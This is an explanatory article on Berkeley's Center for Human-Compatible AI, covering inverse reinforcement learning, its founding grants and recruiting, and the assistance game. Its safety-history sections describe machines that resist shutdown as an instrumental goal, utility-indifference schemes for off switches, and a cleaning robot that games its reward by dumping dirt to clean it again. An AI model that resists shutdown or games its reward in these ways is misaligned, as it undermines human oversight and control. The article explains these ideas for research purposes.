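# Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI and the robotics researchers it drew into value alignment

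## What robotics and AI safety each brought to the problem before 2016

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, launched the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) there in August 2016 to work on value alignment, the problem of making a machine's objective match what the people it serves want. The co-investigators included the roboticists Anca Dragan and Pieter Abbeel, and many of the center's methods over the next four years built on earlier work in robotics.

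The center drew on two largely separate literatures. Since the late 1990s, researchers in robotics and machine learning had worked on inferring what people want from what they do. A smaller, more scattered group of writers had warned for much longer that a capable machine with the wrong objective could do great harm and might be hard to stop. Knowing what each literature already contained makes it easier to judge whether the Berkeley papers restated an engineering problem or brought in a worry about advanced AI.

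### A vacuum cleaner as a decision problem

Most of this work uses the Markov decision process (MDP), a standard way to describe a machine that makes a series of decisions. The *state* records what matters at a given moment, which for a robot vacuum cleaner in a two-room flat is where the robot is and which rooms are dirty. The robot's *actions* are sucking, moving to the other room and emptying its bin. *Transition probabilities* give the chance of each next state after each action. For example, sucking might clean the room nine times in ten. The *reward function* gives a number to each state or action, and a *discount factor* slightly below one makes later rewards count for a little less than earlier ones. A *policy* is a rule that picks an action in every state. Solving the MDP means finding the policy with the highest expected total of discounted reward.

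A designer has to express everything they care about through the reward function, and one that looks sensible can go badly wrong. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) repeats an example about a cleaning robot from Russell and Peter Norvig's AI textbook. If the designer rewards each act of cleaning up dirt, the robot's best policy is to keep dumping the dirt out and cleaning it up again. Suppose sucking always works, each successful suck earns one point and the discount factor is 0.99. Cleaning both rooms and stopping takes three steps (suck, move, suck) and earns 1 + 0.99², or about 2 points. Alternating between sucking and dumping forever earns 1 + 0.99² + 0.99⁴ + ..., or about 50 points.

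In a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), the robot does not see the state directly. It receives an observation that depends on the state, such as a reading from a dirt sensor that is sometimes wrong. It therefore keeps a belief, which is a probability for each possible state, and updates it after every observation. *A Survey of POMDP Solution Techniques* points out that a POMDP reduces to an ordinary MDP if the observation always equals the state. The hidden part of the state may be non-physical, such as which room the owner wants clean before guests arrive.

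In an ordinary Markov decision process (MDP), a robot that is uncertain about the reward can plan as if the reward were its expected value. If there is a 60% chance that the owner values a clean kitchen at 10 points and a 40% chance that the owner does not care, the best policy is the same as if a clean kitchen were worth 6 points. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues describe this result as well known, but add that it holds only if the robot cannot learn more about the reward as it acts. If the owner's behavior carries information about the reward, a robot that plans only for the average ignores that information.

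### Inferring the reward from behavior

Roboticists regularly ran into the problem of wrong rewards in their work. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2004), Abbeel and Andrew Ng, then both at Stanford, wrote that in practice engineers tweaked the reward function by hand until the robot behaved as they wanted. They thought this was a significant barrier to wider use of reinforcement learning, in which a machine learns to collect reward. In their example of highway driving, a competent driver easily trades off following distance, speed, lane and distance from the curb, but could not write down the weight given to each.

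Russell's *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments*, a three-page abstract for a 1998 conference on computational learning theory, introduced what is now called inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which means finding the reward function that explains someone's behavior. Rudolf Kálmán had posed a similar inverse problem in control theory in 1964. According to *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Russell mentioned a scientific use for IRL in building computational models of human and animal behavior, which are difficult to specify by hand.

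Ng and Russell gave the first algorithms two years later, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. They found that many reward functions fit the same behavior, a difficulty that persists today. A reward of zero everywhere fits any behavior, since every policy is then equally good. To choose among the rewards that fit, they used a rule of thumb, preferring one under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by as much as possible.

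Abbeel and Ng found a way to learn from an expert without resolving the ambiguity. They assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of known features of the state, written R(s) = w · φ(s), where φ lists the features (which lane the car is in, how near the next car is) and w holds the unknown weights. The value of a policy is then w · μ, where μ is the policy's *feature expectations*, the expected discounted total of each feature. If the weights are bounded, two policies with nearly the same μ earn nearly the same reward whatever the true weights are. The learner can therefore do about as well as the expert just by matching the expert's feature expectations.

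The procedure starts with an arbitrary policy and looks for weights under which the expert outscores every policy found so far by the widest margin. It then computes the best policy for those weights, adds it to the collection, and repeats until the margin is negligible. Abbeel and Ng proved that the procedure stops after a limited number of rounds and yields a policy that scores about as well as the expert's on the expert's unknown reward. They stated that it may never recover that reward.

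Abbeel and Ng tested their algorithm on a simulated car, which one of them drove for two minutes in each of five styles. The "nice" style put avoiding collisions first, while the "nasty" style aimed to hit as many cars as possible. The algorithm reproduced all five styles, though this judgment was qualitative because there was no true reward to score against and the researchers picked the final policies by inspection. The learned weight on collisions was −0.08 for the nice driver and +0.23 for the nasty one. The method succeeded as engineering, but it was meant only to pass on the demonstrator's purpose, whatever that was. Abbeel and Ng remarked in a footnote, without pursuing the point, that the "true" reward in driving is perhaps "personal happiness", and that the practical problem is to express this as a function of the states.

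### From a choice to a belief

People also make mistakes, which an algorithm that assumes a perfect expert cannot explain well. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) dealt with error and ambiguity together. Many probability distributions over a person's possible paths match the observed feature totals. Ziebart and colleagues chose the one with maximum entropy, which adds no preference beyond what the data require. Under this distribution, a path's probability is proportional to the exponential of its reward, so equally good paths are equally likely and better paths are exponentially more likely. The later Berkeley papers rely heavily on this model, which is called noisily rational or Boltzmann-rational.

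A choice between two options shows how it works. The owner of the vacuum cleaner can set it down in the kitchen or in the study. The model gives

P(kitchen) = exp(β × R_kitchen) / [exp(β × R_kitchen) + exp(β × R_study)]

where R is what each option is worth to the owner and β measures how reliably the owner picks the better one. At β = 0 the choice is a coin flip; at high β the owner almost never errs. (Some papers divide by β instead, which reverses the scale.)

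Suppose the robot starts with two equally likely hypotheses, that the kitchen is worth one point more than the study or one point less. With β = 1, an owner who prefers the kitchen chooses it with probability 0.73, and an owner who prefers the study chooses the kitchen with probability 0.27. When the robot sees the owner choose the kitchen, it applies Bayes' theorem, multiplying each hypothesis's starting probability by the probability of that choice and rescaling. Its belief that the owner prefers the kitchen rises from 0.5 to 0.73. A second kitchen choice raises it to 0.88. If the owner had picked the study the second time, the belief would have returned to 0.5, so a mistaken choice lowers the robot's confidence without ruling out the correct hypothesis.

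The answer depends a good deal on β. With β = 3, a single choice would have moved the belief to 0.95, so a robot that overestimates how reliably its owner chooses becomes too sure too quickly. The formula uses β only to multiply the difference in reward, so an owner who cares three times as much but chooses a third as reliably produces exactly the same pattern of choices. The robot can't distinguish the two owners by watching these choices, however many it sees.

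Ziebart and colleagues, at Carnegie Mellon University, fitted their model to GPS data from 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers, covering twelve weeks and more than 100,000 miles. The road network had over 300,000 segments, and they described each route by 22 counts of road types, speeds, lanes and turns. On trips held back for testing, the predicted routes shared 78.8% of their distance with the routes the drivers took. The figure was 72.4% for a model that picks the fastest route and 77.7% for the best rival IRL method, so the gain over other IRL methods was small. The model could also predict a driver's destination from part of a journey. Bayes' theorem gives each possible destination a probability, which is lower if the roads taken so far are a poor way to get there.

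Ramachandran and Amir had published a Bayesian version of IRL in 2007, which combines prior knowledge with an expert's actions to produce a probability distribution over reward functions. It models noise in the expert's choices by applying the exponential rule to each action separately, according to the value of what follows. Ziebart and colleagues objected with an example of three equally good routes, two of which begin with the same turn. The action-by-action rule gives the third route a 50% chance and the other two 25% each, although the driver has no reason to favor any of them.

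### Robots and assistants around people

In all of these methods, the learner watches a person and later acts alone. Researchers at Oregon State University and Indiana University instead had the learner and the person work on the same task. In *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance*, Fern, Natarajan and colleagues (2014) describe an assistant that sees the world and the user's actions, which they model as a POMDP where only the user's goal is hidden. Each time the user acts, the assistant multiplies the probability of each goal by the chance that a user with that goal would have acted that way. For a new user, it calculates those chances with the noisily rational formula, because the researchers reasoned that many of the tasks people want help with are tedious but easy to do well. They had published the core of the model in 2007, with people with dementia among the intended users.

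The assistant then scores each action it could take by averaging the action's value over the possible goals, weighted by their probabilities. When the goal is still very unclear, doing nothing often scores highest.

In one experiment, twelve graduate students cooked dishes in a simulated kitchen with eight recipes, while the assistant opened shelves, fetched ingredients and heated the bowl. It cut the number of actions the students had to take by 64% or 54%, depending on how it estimated the value of its actions. These figures probably understate the benefit, because the baseline is a perfect user working alone. The version that saved more work acted sooner, while the other tended to wait until one goal was clearly the most likely. Acting sooner carried little risk here, because a wrong guess wasted only a few steps in a game.

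The model has two limits that matter for later work. The designer has to list the possible goals in advance, and the user behaves as if the assistant were not there, so neither the user nor the assistant acts in order to be understood.

As a researcher at Carnegie Mellon's Robotics Institute, Dragan studied how people watching a robot infer what it is about to do. *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) distinguished two properties of motion. Motion is predictable if it matches what an observer who knows the goal would expect, and legible if an observer who does not know the goal can work it out quickly. The two can conflict. If a robot arm is reaching for the right-hand of two objects, the predictable path is an efficient one, but the early part of that path may suit either object. In an example from Robohub's *Planning robot motions that humans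 can relate to*, the arm swings further to the right than it needs to, which makes the goal clear sooner.

The mathematics assumes that observers expect efficient action, an idea Dragan and Srinivasa took from psychological work on how people interpret what others do. The planner then searches for the motion most likely to lead an observer to guess the robot's intent correctly. In *Generating Legible Motion* (2013), Dragan and Srinivasa limited how far the motion could stray from what observers expect, and tested the limit on novice users. Departing from the expected motion increased legibility within the limit, but beyond it the motion became confusing and people lost confidence that they knew what the robot intended. So by 2013 Dragan had a working model of a robot that gives up some efficiency to help a person guess what it intends.

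### Machines with the wrong purpose

The AI safety literature began separately, with much bigger stakes. In a 1951 radio address, Alan Turing suggested that people might keep thinking machines in a subservient position by "turning off the power at strategic moments", but he still found the prospect humbling. Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, wrote in 1960 that if we cannot interfere effectively with a machine once it is running, we had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". Hadfield-Menell and colleagues open their paper on cooperative IRL with that passage.

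Steve Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that switching a machine off, the obvious reply to Wiener's warning, may not be so easy. Self-preservation is likely to be an *instrumental goal*, a subgoal that helps with almost any other goal. A machine that is indifferent to its own survival still has a reason to avoid shutdown if shutdown would leave its task undone. Russell's version was that you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues report that some people argued in 2015 that an AI would have no reason to resist shutdown unless somebody explicitly programmed it to preserve itself. That does not really answer Omohundro's argument, which requires only that a machine have a goal and be able to see that shutdown would interfere with it.

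In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that a machine far more capable than people, with almost any fixed final goal, would have reason to gather resources and to stop its operators from changing that goal. He also considered having such a machine learn human values instead of being given them, but he treated this as a direction for research and offered no working method.

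In 2015, Nate Soares and colleagues, most of them at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Berkeley nonprofit unconnected to the university, tried to express part of this mathematically. They asked how to modify an agent with a given utility function (a score for outcomes, much like a reward function) so that it would accept shutdown and otherwise behave as before. The best result they found was to make the agent indifferent to whether it is shut down. Suppose the agent expects 10 points from finishing its task and none from shutdown, so it prefers to disable the switch. The designers can add a bonus for shutdown. If the bonus is 9, the agent still prefers to disable the switch, and if it is 11, the agent would rather switch itself off. At exactly 10 it has no preference, so it also has no reason to keep the switch working.

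### Where each side stopped

The roboticists treated the reward as a detail of the task. Abbeel and Ng wanted it to get a good driving policy, Ziebart and colleagues to predict routes, and Fern and colleagues to save users clicks and keystrokes. Abbeel and Ng showed that if the chosen features miss part of what the expert cares about, the loss grows in proportion to the size of the miss. That is reassuring for lane-keeping, but much less so for a system whose designers have left out something large. None of this work considers whether a machine might resist the person. One simplified version of Fern and colleagues' model assumes that the assistant's actions never hurt the user, an assumption Wiener and Omohundro doubted.

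The safety writers, by contrast, had a reason to care about wrong objectives in general but very little that anyone could run, measure or improve. *The Off-Switch Game* describes earlier debate about the danger as relying largely on "informal arguments", a description that helped make the case for its own formal model. Soares and colleagues had already offered a formal treatment, but their agent's utility function was fixed in advance, and the agent learned nothing about what people wanted when somebody reached for the switch. The tools for that kind of learning were in the robotics papers.

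The two fields overlapped somewhat. Russell had posed IRL in 1998 and was publicly voicing concern about advanced AI before the center opened, and by 2010 a mainstream textbook included the example of the vacuum cleaner that dumps its own dirt. The work that came closest to connecting the fields was Fern and colleagues' hidden-goal assistant, in which a machine works for someone whose aims it does not know. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues later classed it as a special case of their assistance game, but wrote that it treated the person as part of the environment and so could not represent someone with a reason to teach.

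## How the center was founded and how it recruited

The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) was a deliberate, funded attempt to join the two fields, which Fern and colleagues had brought close together without intending to. CHAI dates the public announcement to August 29, 2016, in *UC Berkeley Launches Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence*. At the launch, Russell raised both a robotics problem and a long-term concern. He described a household robot that, told to clean the bath, might use a white dress as a rag because it lacked the information that a clean dress is worth more than a clean bath. He also said that AI systems must remain under human control even if their abilities come to exceed ours.

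### The founding grant

The main grant came from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), which treats potential risks from advanced AI as one of its focus areas. It recommended $5,555,550 over five years, about half of the roughly $11 million in AI grants it reported for 2016 in *Our Progress in 2016 and Plans for 2017*.

The grant named seven professors as co-investigators and collaborators. Abbeel and Dragan were in computer science at Berkeley, and Tom Griffiths, who builds computational models of human thinking, was in psychology there. Bart Selman and Joseph Halpern were computer scientists at Cornell. Selman worked on automated reasoning, and Halpern worked on game theory and the logic of knowledge. Michael Wellman, who studies game theory among software agents, and Satinder Singh Baveja, who studies reinforcement learning, were at the University of Michigan. Only Abbeel and Dragan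 were roboticists, so any influence on robotics had to come mostly through them and their students.

Members of the group had different worries about AI. In June 2016, before the launch, Selman spoke at a safety event, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Colloquium Series on Robust and Beneficial AI*. But in *How UC Berkeley's New Center Could Prevent a Military A.I. Apocalypse*, when Joe Carmichael asked him which AI catastrophe was most likely, he described an arms race in autonomous weapons and did not mention machines that resist their operators.

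Open Philanthropy listed four topics that the center might study. The first was value alignment, for example through inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) from several kinds of evidence, such as text and video. The others were how to define a reward in terms that are vague or hard to observe ("health", "death"), how human values are structured given that people are inconsistent and can calculate only so much, and conceptual questions such as how to trade off one person's interests against another's. Open Philanthropy did not mention robots in any of the four, although much of IRL's development came from robotics.

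The funder gave three reasons to expect a center to help build the field. It expected that researchers curious about AI safety would find it much easier to learn about the subject and perhaps make a career of it. People already working on safety might have more time for it and do better work. A well-funded center at a major university might also secure the subject's place within machine learning and AI. Only the hope of new careers strictly concerns recruitment, and the grant could have achieved the other two aims without any roboticists moving into AI safety.

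Open Philanthropy also wanted to support Russell personally. It knew of no comparably senior, mainstream academic who was more focused on the risks it had in mind.

Russell estimated that the center could spend $1.5 million to $2 million in its first year and eventually about $7 million a year. Open Philanthropy's grant averaged $1.1 million a year. Russell also had about $340,000 from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, $280,000 from the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, and $1.5 million over ten years from the Leverhulme Trust, but he already had plans for most of that money. He had also applied to the National Science Foundation for $7 million to $10 million over ten years. That application was still pending, and Open Philanthropy thought the competition too stiff to wait for the result. It understood that Russell would not announce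 a center of this kind without substantial new money, and it knew of nobody else likely to provide much soon, so the center's existence probably depended on this grant.

When it made the grant, Open Philanthropy forecast a 50% chance that in two years the center would both be spending at least $2 million a year and have a reputation in the field that at least one of the funder's technical advisers considered reasonably good. Open Philanthropy typically scores such forecasts when it considers renewing a grant and logs the scores in its own database. It does not appear to have published the score for this one.

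The condition about reputation very likely came true. In Open Philanthropy's 2017 suggestions for donors, Daniel Dewey, who worked on its AI grants, noted that NIPS, a leading machine learning conference, had chosen the center's paper *Inverse Reward Design* for an oral presentation. He knew of no AI safety paper that mainstream academics had received better. Dewey worked for the funder, but the conference's reviewers did not, and the forecast required only one favorable adviser.

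It is harder to tell whether the center was spending $2 million a year by August 2018. An outside estimate, based on financial details from the center, put its 2019 budget at around $3 million. That makes the earlier figure plausible but doesn't establish what the center spent in 2018. Even a definite answer would not show whether the forecast was good, because a 50% probability is consistent with either outcome.

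Open Philanthropy continued to fund the center. Some of the money went to the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), a nonprofit that could hire people to work with the center.

| Date | Amount | Recipient | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2016 | $5,555,550 over five years | UC Berkeley | Launching the center |
| January 2019 | $250,000 | BERI | Machine learning engineers for the center |
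| November 2019 | $200,000 over two years | UC Berkeley | Research by graduate students and postdocs |
| November 2019 | $705,000 over two years | BERI | Continued work with the center, including machine learning researchers |
| January 2021 | $11,955,246 over five years | UC Berkeley | Renewal, for more research and student training |

According to Good Ventures' *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — CHAI ML Engineers* (2019), professors and students had given Open Philanthropy the impression that help from engineers would speed up the center's work. Open Philanthropy described its direct grant of 2019 as a supplement to the founding grant, and it also paid BERI to support the center for two more years. The renewal was more than twice the founding grant, though Open Philanthropy updated the amount in April 2024. The size of the renewal suggests that Open Philanthropy was satisfied, but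 its aim was to build a field of AI safety, and it could be satisfied with progress on that aim whatever happened in robotics.

### Two roboticists who were already close to the problem

Abbeel had to change his research the least, since he had published the apprenticeship learning paper with Ng twelve years before the center opened. Joining gave him a new reason to work on a subject he already knew.

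Talking to Lex Fridman in *Human-Robot Interaction and Reward Engineering*, Dragan called the move into robotics somewhat accidental. After competing in mathematics as a child in Romania and studying at a little-known university in Germany, Dragan applied to several American graduate programs, and only Carnegie Mellon's Robotics Institute accepted. Robotics appealed as a way to apply optimization, and most of the PhD was about getting robot arms to handle objects. Russell influenced Dragan before they were colleagues. In the Future of Life Institute's short profile *Anca Dragan*, Dragan credits Russell and Norvig's textbook with sparking an interest in AI while studying computer science.

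Dragan told Fridman that a robot's task changes in two ways once the robot has to help somebody. The robot has to coordinate with other people acting in the same space, and it should pursue what its user wants, which may not be what its programmer wrote down. A person may want a clean house but also care how the robot cleans it and how close it comes. This is a household example of value alignment, and Dragan presented it as an ordinary part of human-robot interaction, without mentioning advanced AI.

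In a later conference abstract, *What to optimize for*, Dragan traces the interest back to graduate school. It began as an intuition that deciding what to optimize was a deeper and harder question than how to optimize it, and became central once Dragan had a lab at Berkeley. People tend to see their careers as more consistent in hindsight than they were, and by the time of the abstract Dragan worked at Google DeepMind, where the question had become even more prominent. The Carnegie Mellon papers on legible motion only partly support the account, because in them the person infers the robot's goal, while the center's work mostly needed the robot to infer the person's.

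Neither account describes a moment of conversion. Dragan's concern about wrong objectives did not depend on expecting human-level machines soon, and in a later profile for the Future of Life Institute she was highly skeptical that they were near.

### An adviser back from sabbatical

Dylan Hadfield-Menell, first author of the paper on cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), changed direction along the way. The MIT School of Engineering's *Dylan Hadfield-Menell* mentions an interest in integrated task and motion planning, which means working out both what steps a robot should take and how it should move to carry them out. Hadfield-Menell brought that interest to a PhD at Berkeley.

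In a 2018 interview with Lucas Perry, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Inferring Human Preferences*, Hadfield-Menell said that an adviser, presumably Russell, came back from a sabbatical towards the end of the first year and began talking about value alignment and existential risk from AI. Hadfield-Menell started to think about misaligned objectives, and about a year later made them the main subject of the PhD. Perry summed this up as a shift from practical robotics to value alignment and AI safety, and Hadfield-Menell agreed.

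According to the interview, Hadfield-Menell was a fifth-year student in April 2018, and so probably started in autumn 2013. The conversations with the adviser would then have begun around mid-2014 and the full commitment to alignment in 2015, which fits Hadfield-Menell's remark that alignment had been the main topic for the past three years. All of this happened before the center was founded and before Berkeley offered any course on the subject.

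This is the best evidence that long-term concern drew a roboticist into value alignment. The roboticist, who had been working on something else, describes this first-hand and names existential risk as part of what the adviser was talking about. It is also evidence about one professor's influence on one student, before there was an institution to join.

Russell, Abbeel and Dragan came to advise Hadfield-Menell jointly, and the four of them wrote the CIRL paper. Joint advising later became a regular form of training at the center. Students could draw on Russell's argument about wrong objectives, Abbeel's experience with learning from demonstrations and Dragan's experience with robots around people, and the three professors had a reason to write papers together. When Russell presented the work in January 2017, the title slide of *Provably Beneficial AI* credited Hadfield-Menell, Smitha Milli,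 Dragan, Abbeel and Griffiths. Within five months of the launch, three of the center's seven co-investigators, all from Berkeley, were collaborating on it.

### The course of spring 2016

Russell and Dragan taught a graduate course called Human-Compatible AI in spring 2016, some months before the center opened under nearly the same name. Most of what is known about the course's effects, and most figures on the center's recruiting, come from the *Progress Report* (2020) by Russell and the center's staff. They completed it in September 2020, about four months before the grant was renewed, when they had good reason to present the center's record favorably.

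Jaime Fisac was one of the students who came in through the course. Fisac was doing a PhD in control, intelligent systems and robotics, and worked on keeping autonomous vehicles and drones from hitting things. This is safety in the traditional engineering sense, in which the designer knows which outcomes are bad and tries to guarantee that the machine avoids them. Russell and the staff write that Fisac's interest in the center's mission began with the 2016 course and continued as Fisac regularly attended the center's seminar.

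Fisac then worked on value alignment while continuing his research on collision avoidance. With Dragan, Griffiths and other students, he worked on solving the assistance game when the human is trying to teach and the robot knows it. According to CHAI's *Jaime Fernandez Fisac*, he also hopes that designing safe robots in the short term will give insight into the broader, long-term problem of AI safety. He contributed ideas to *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety* (2020), a long analysis by Andrew Critch and David Krueger of how research might bear on human extinction.

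Milli's route is less well documented. Russell and the staff say only that the center's courses helped interest Milli, along with Fisac and Neel Alex. They list three courses, the last two of which ran in fall 2018 and spring 2020. Milli was already on Russell's title slide in January 2017, so any course that drew Milli in must have been the first. By May 2017 Milli was first author of a paper with Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and Russell on whether robots should be obedient.

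Russell and Critch taught Safety and Control for Artificial General Intelligence in 2018. Critch came from AI safety. According to *Timeline of Center for Human-Compatible AI*, a chronology by Issa Rice, Critch had taken leave from MIRI to help launch the center and became its first research scientist in March 2018. In 2020 Russell taught Foundations for Beneficial AI with two philosophers, Lara Buchak and Wesley Holliday, and an economist, Shachar Kariv. Student instructors reported that preparing the new courses helped them understand the field better. The only course with a roboticist among its teachers came before the center existed, and later courses moved towards advanced AI and the social sciences.

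### Collaborators in neighboring labs

Dorsa Sadigh came to the center through a collaboration with Dragan. Sadigh was a PhD student in the Berkeley lab of Shankar Sastry, who works on control theory and robotics, and the collaboration grew out of Sadigh's search for a formal way to bring people into the work. Russell was not Sadigh's adviser, and as far as Russell and the staff report, Sadigh did not take the course. Sadigh finished the PhD in 2017, having done most of it before the center launched.

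Russell and the staff describe an engineering need here. An autonomous car shares the road with human drivers, and a planner that treats them as moving obstacles will misjudge what they do. Dragan had methods for modeling people as agents with goals. By this account, Sadigh may not have been worried about advanced AI at the time, but later spoke at the center's workshops and helped run an AI safety center at Stanford.

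Andrea Bajcsy's path to the subject is even less clear. Russell and the staff credit Bajcsy as a co-author, with Andreea Bobu, Fisac and Dragan, of a 2020 paper in a robotics journal about robots learning from physical corrections, but they don't describe that path. A student could have come to that paper through Dragan's robotics research alone, and a list of the center's publications wouldn't show whether that happened.

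The weekly seminars, one series technical and the other interdisciplinary, brought such people together with the safety researchers. The technical speakers included Eric Drexler of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, the machine learning researchers Aleksander Madry and Cynthia Rudin, and Chelsea Finn, who works on robot learning.

The center's graduate students thought informal contact mattered even more than courses and seminars. They mentioned mentoring one another, arguing, and sharing a building with the rest of Berkeley's AI researchers. Introducing an interview with Hadfield-Menell, Daniel Filan, another of the PhD students, recalls their many long conversations during the first couple of years of the PhD and credits them with shaping Filan's view of research on existential risk from AI (Filan, 2021). Hadfield-Menell, whose own plans had changed because of an adviser's talk in 2014,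 was now having a similar effect on younger students.

### Applicants who already cared about safety

In 2017 Dewey reported that, according to the center's researchers, many applicants to Berkeley's AI PhD program mentioned AI safety as a possible focus. In 2020 Russell and the staff wrote that more and more applicants were mentioning CHAI itself to the admissions committee of Berkeley's AI lab, which included several of the center's investigators. Six new PhD students joined in fall 2020 to study with Russell and Dragan, a record for the center, which by then had roughly 25 PhD students.

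A well-funded center with a famous director very likely attracted applicants. But both reports come from people at the center, and neither gives the number of these applicants or their share of the total. Interest in AI safety was growing in many places, and applicants tailor their statements to the department. The same committee could have compared its files from 2015 and 2020, or asked colleagues at Stanford what they were seeing.

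Rohin Shah came through this channel. Shah had been a PhD student in the theory of programming languages, working with Ras Bodik, and switched to AI safety before having any link to robotics. Shah joined the center in fall 2017 and by 2019 had written papers with Abbeel and Dragan on inferring preferences from the state of the world and on learning people's biases while learning their rewards. Shah also started the *Alignment Newsletter*, a weekly digest of safety research, which had more than 1,700 subscribers by 2020.

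Researchers at the center moved between robotics and safety in both directions. Fisac came from robotics and learned about long-term safety, while Shah came for safety and learned tools that roboticists had developed. Their papers look rather alike, so a count of the center's publications would not show their different starting points.

Internships probably worked more like Shah's route than Fisac's. Founders Pledge's *Center for Human-Compatible AI*, a charity's recommendation to donors, reports about seven interns a year. Some were students and others had technical jobs and wanted to move into safety research, so they had been persuaded before they arrived. The center's graduate students chose and supervised them. Open Philanthropy later gave BERI $500,000 over two years for interns' stipends, software and computing. These figures don't show how many interns stayed in the field or how many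 had a background in robotics.

### Workshops by recommendation

The center also invited outsiders to an annual workshop, first held on May 5–6, 2017, according to Rice's chronology. By the center's own count, attendance rose from 30 that year to 50 in 2018, 90 in 2019 and 150 in 2020. (Founders Pledge gives 85 for 2019.) The 2020 increase is not comparable with the earlier ones because the pandemic moved that year's workshop online. The in-person event had cost the organizers about $1,000 per attendee, and online attendees did not need hotels.

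Russell and the staff drew up the guest list from past participants' recommendations. They describe the guests as professors, students and researchers with a strong interest in reducing existential risk from advanced AI, along with some newcomers each year. A list made this way will grow through the friends and colleagues of people who are already convinced. It may still occasionally include a skeptical roboticist, but the center did not report how many newcomers came or what fields they worked in.

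A little over half of the participants in 2020 reported that they had made significant changes to their work because of the workshop. That is a high figure for an online event, but participants decided for themselves what counted as significant, and people who enjoy a workshop are the most likely to credit it. A more concrete outcome was that four attendees from the University of Toronto, Gillian Hadfield, Sheila McIlraith, David Duvenaud and Roger Grosse, were preparing a proposal for an institute on AI safety and governance, worth $12 million to $24 million, at the time of the progress report. Hadfield was already affiliated with the center, and none of the four is primarily a roboticist.

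### Recruiting or relabeling

Russell and the staff named "intellectual recruitment" as one of the center's goals, by which they meant stimulating and maintaining serious interest in beneficial AI, both within the field and across disciplines. As evidence that it worked, they reported that 33 of Sadigh's 44 papers since July 2016 (75%) and 12 of Fisac's 21 (57%) had been on topics directly related to the center's research goals.

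They use the word "related" broadly. One of the papers by Sadigh that they single out is about easing congestion on roads shared by human drivers and autonomous cars. They see it as an early example of a problem that will become ubiquitous, many people interacting with many AI systems, and connect it to avoiding potentially catastrophic outcomes. That reading may be fair, and the mathematics of incentives could well transfer, but a transport engineer could describe the same paper without mentioning AI safety. By this standard, much HRI research was related to the center's goals before anyone had the idea of founding it.

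Here, a researcher counts as recruited only if they took up a question they would otherwise have left alone. If they continued the same work and they or someone else described it differently, the work was relabeled. A high count after 2016 could reflect either recruiting or relabeling.

The simplest way to tell them apart is to apply the same test to earlier papers. Russell and the staff credit Sadigh with 62 publications, which leaves about 18 from before July 2016. If 13 or 14 of those were also about people's goals and preferences, the share was already near 75% and little changed, whereas a count of only three would indicate a change. Fisac's total of 36 leaves 15 earlier papers to test the same way. Someone outside the center who can't see the dates should classify the papers, using criteria fixed beforehand.

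Even a clear rise would not show that the center caused it. IRL was already spreading through robotics in these years, partly because of the arrival of autonomous cars, and students elsewhere were moving towards it too. A fair comparison would follow graduates of similar labs without such a center, for instance at Carnegie Mellon. If their papers shifted just as much, the cause was a change across the field.

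The papers' assumptions are a third kind of evidence. Modeling a driver's preferences is standard in robotics, but studying a robot with a reason to disable its own off switch is not. A roboticist who starts writing about the latter has taken up an idea from outside the field, whatever the paper is called. The researchers' own accounts also help, especially where they describe what they gave up, as Hadfield-Menell does. The little that is known about Shah is useful for the same reason, since he left one specialty for another. For Sadigh, the record contains only the center's description and count.

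By the time the center launched, Hadfield-Menell had spent more than a year on value alignment, Russell and Dragan had taught their course, and the first version of the CIRL paper, dated June 9, 2016, was out. The founding grant therefore went partly to an existing collaboration. It paid for that collaboration to grow and gave students like Shah a center to join. Of the roboticists, Fisac comes closest to having been recruited through something the founders organized for that purpose, a course they ran before they had the grant.

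## The assistance game: a robot that does not know its own objective

In 2016 Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Abbeel and Russell modeled value alignment as a game between a human and a robot. Both players are rewarded according to what the human wants, but only the human knows what that is. They called the game cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), and many researchers now call it an assistance game. They expected it to be useful for self-driving cars and personal assistants and, citing Bostrom, for the long-term future of AI.

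### Two flaws in learning by watching

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues saw two flaws in trying to solve the problem with an existing method, inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), in which a robot would infer a person's reward function and then maximize it.

The flaw that is easier to fix is that IRL has the robot adopt the person's reward as its own. A robot could learn by IRL that people often want coffee in the morning, but it should then help them get coffee, not get coffee for itself. The Berkeley group therefore gave the robot one permanent objective, which is to maximize the human's reward. Learning changes only the robot's estimate of what that reward is.

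The other flaw is that IRL assumes the person does the task as efficiently as possible, as if nobody were watching. Someone who makes coffee that way is a poor teacher, because they won't point out the spare coffee or explain what to do if somebody leaves the pot on the hotplate. Standard IRL also doesn't let the robot ask what the button with the steam symbol does, or make a bad first pot under supervision.

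### The rules of the game

A CIRL game extends the Markov decision process (MDP) to two actors. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues write it as

M = ⟨S, {A_H, A_R}, T, {Θ, R}, P₀, γ⟩

The states S, transition probabilities T and discount factor γ work as they do in an MDP, except that the next state depends on an action from each player. A_H is the set of actions the human can take, and A_R is the set the robot can take. Θ is the set of preferences the human might have. R(s, a_H, a_R; θ) is the reward when the players take actions a_H and a_R in state s and the human's preferences are θ. P₀ gives the probability of each combination of starting state and preferences.

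First, a state and a value of θ are drawn at random from P₀. Only the human sees θ, but both players know P₀, so the robot starts with a probability for each possible θ. At every step, both players see the state and choose an action, then see each other's action. They share the same reward, but the robot never sees it, since that would help reveal θ.

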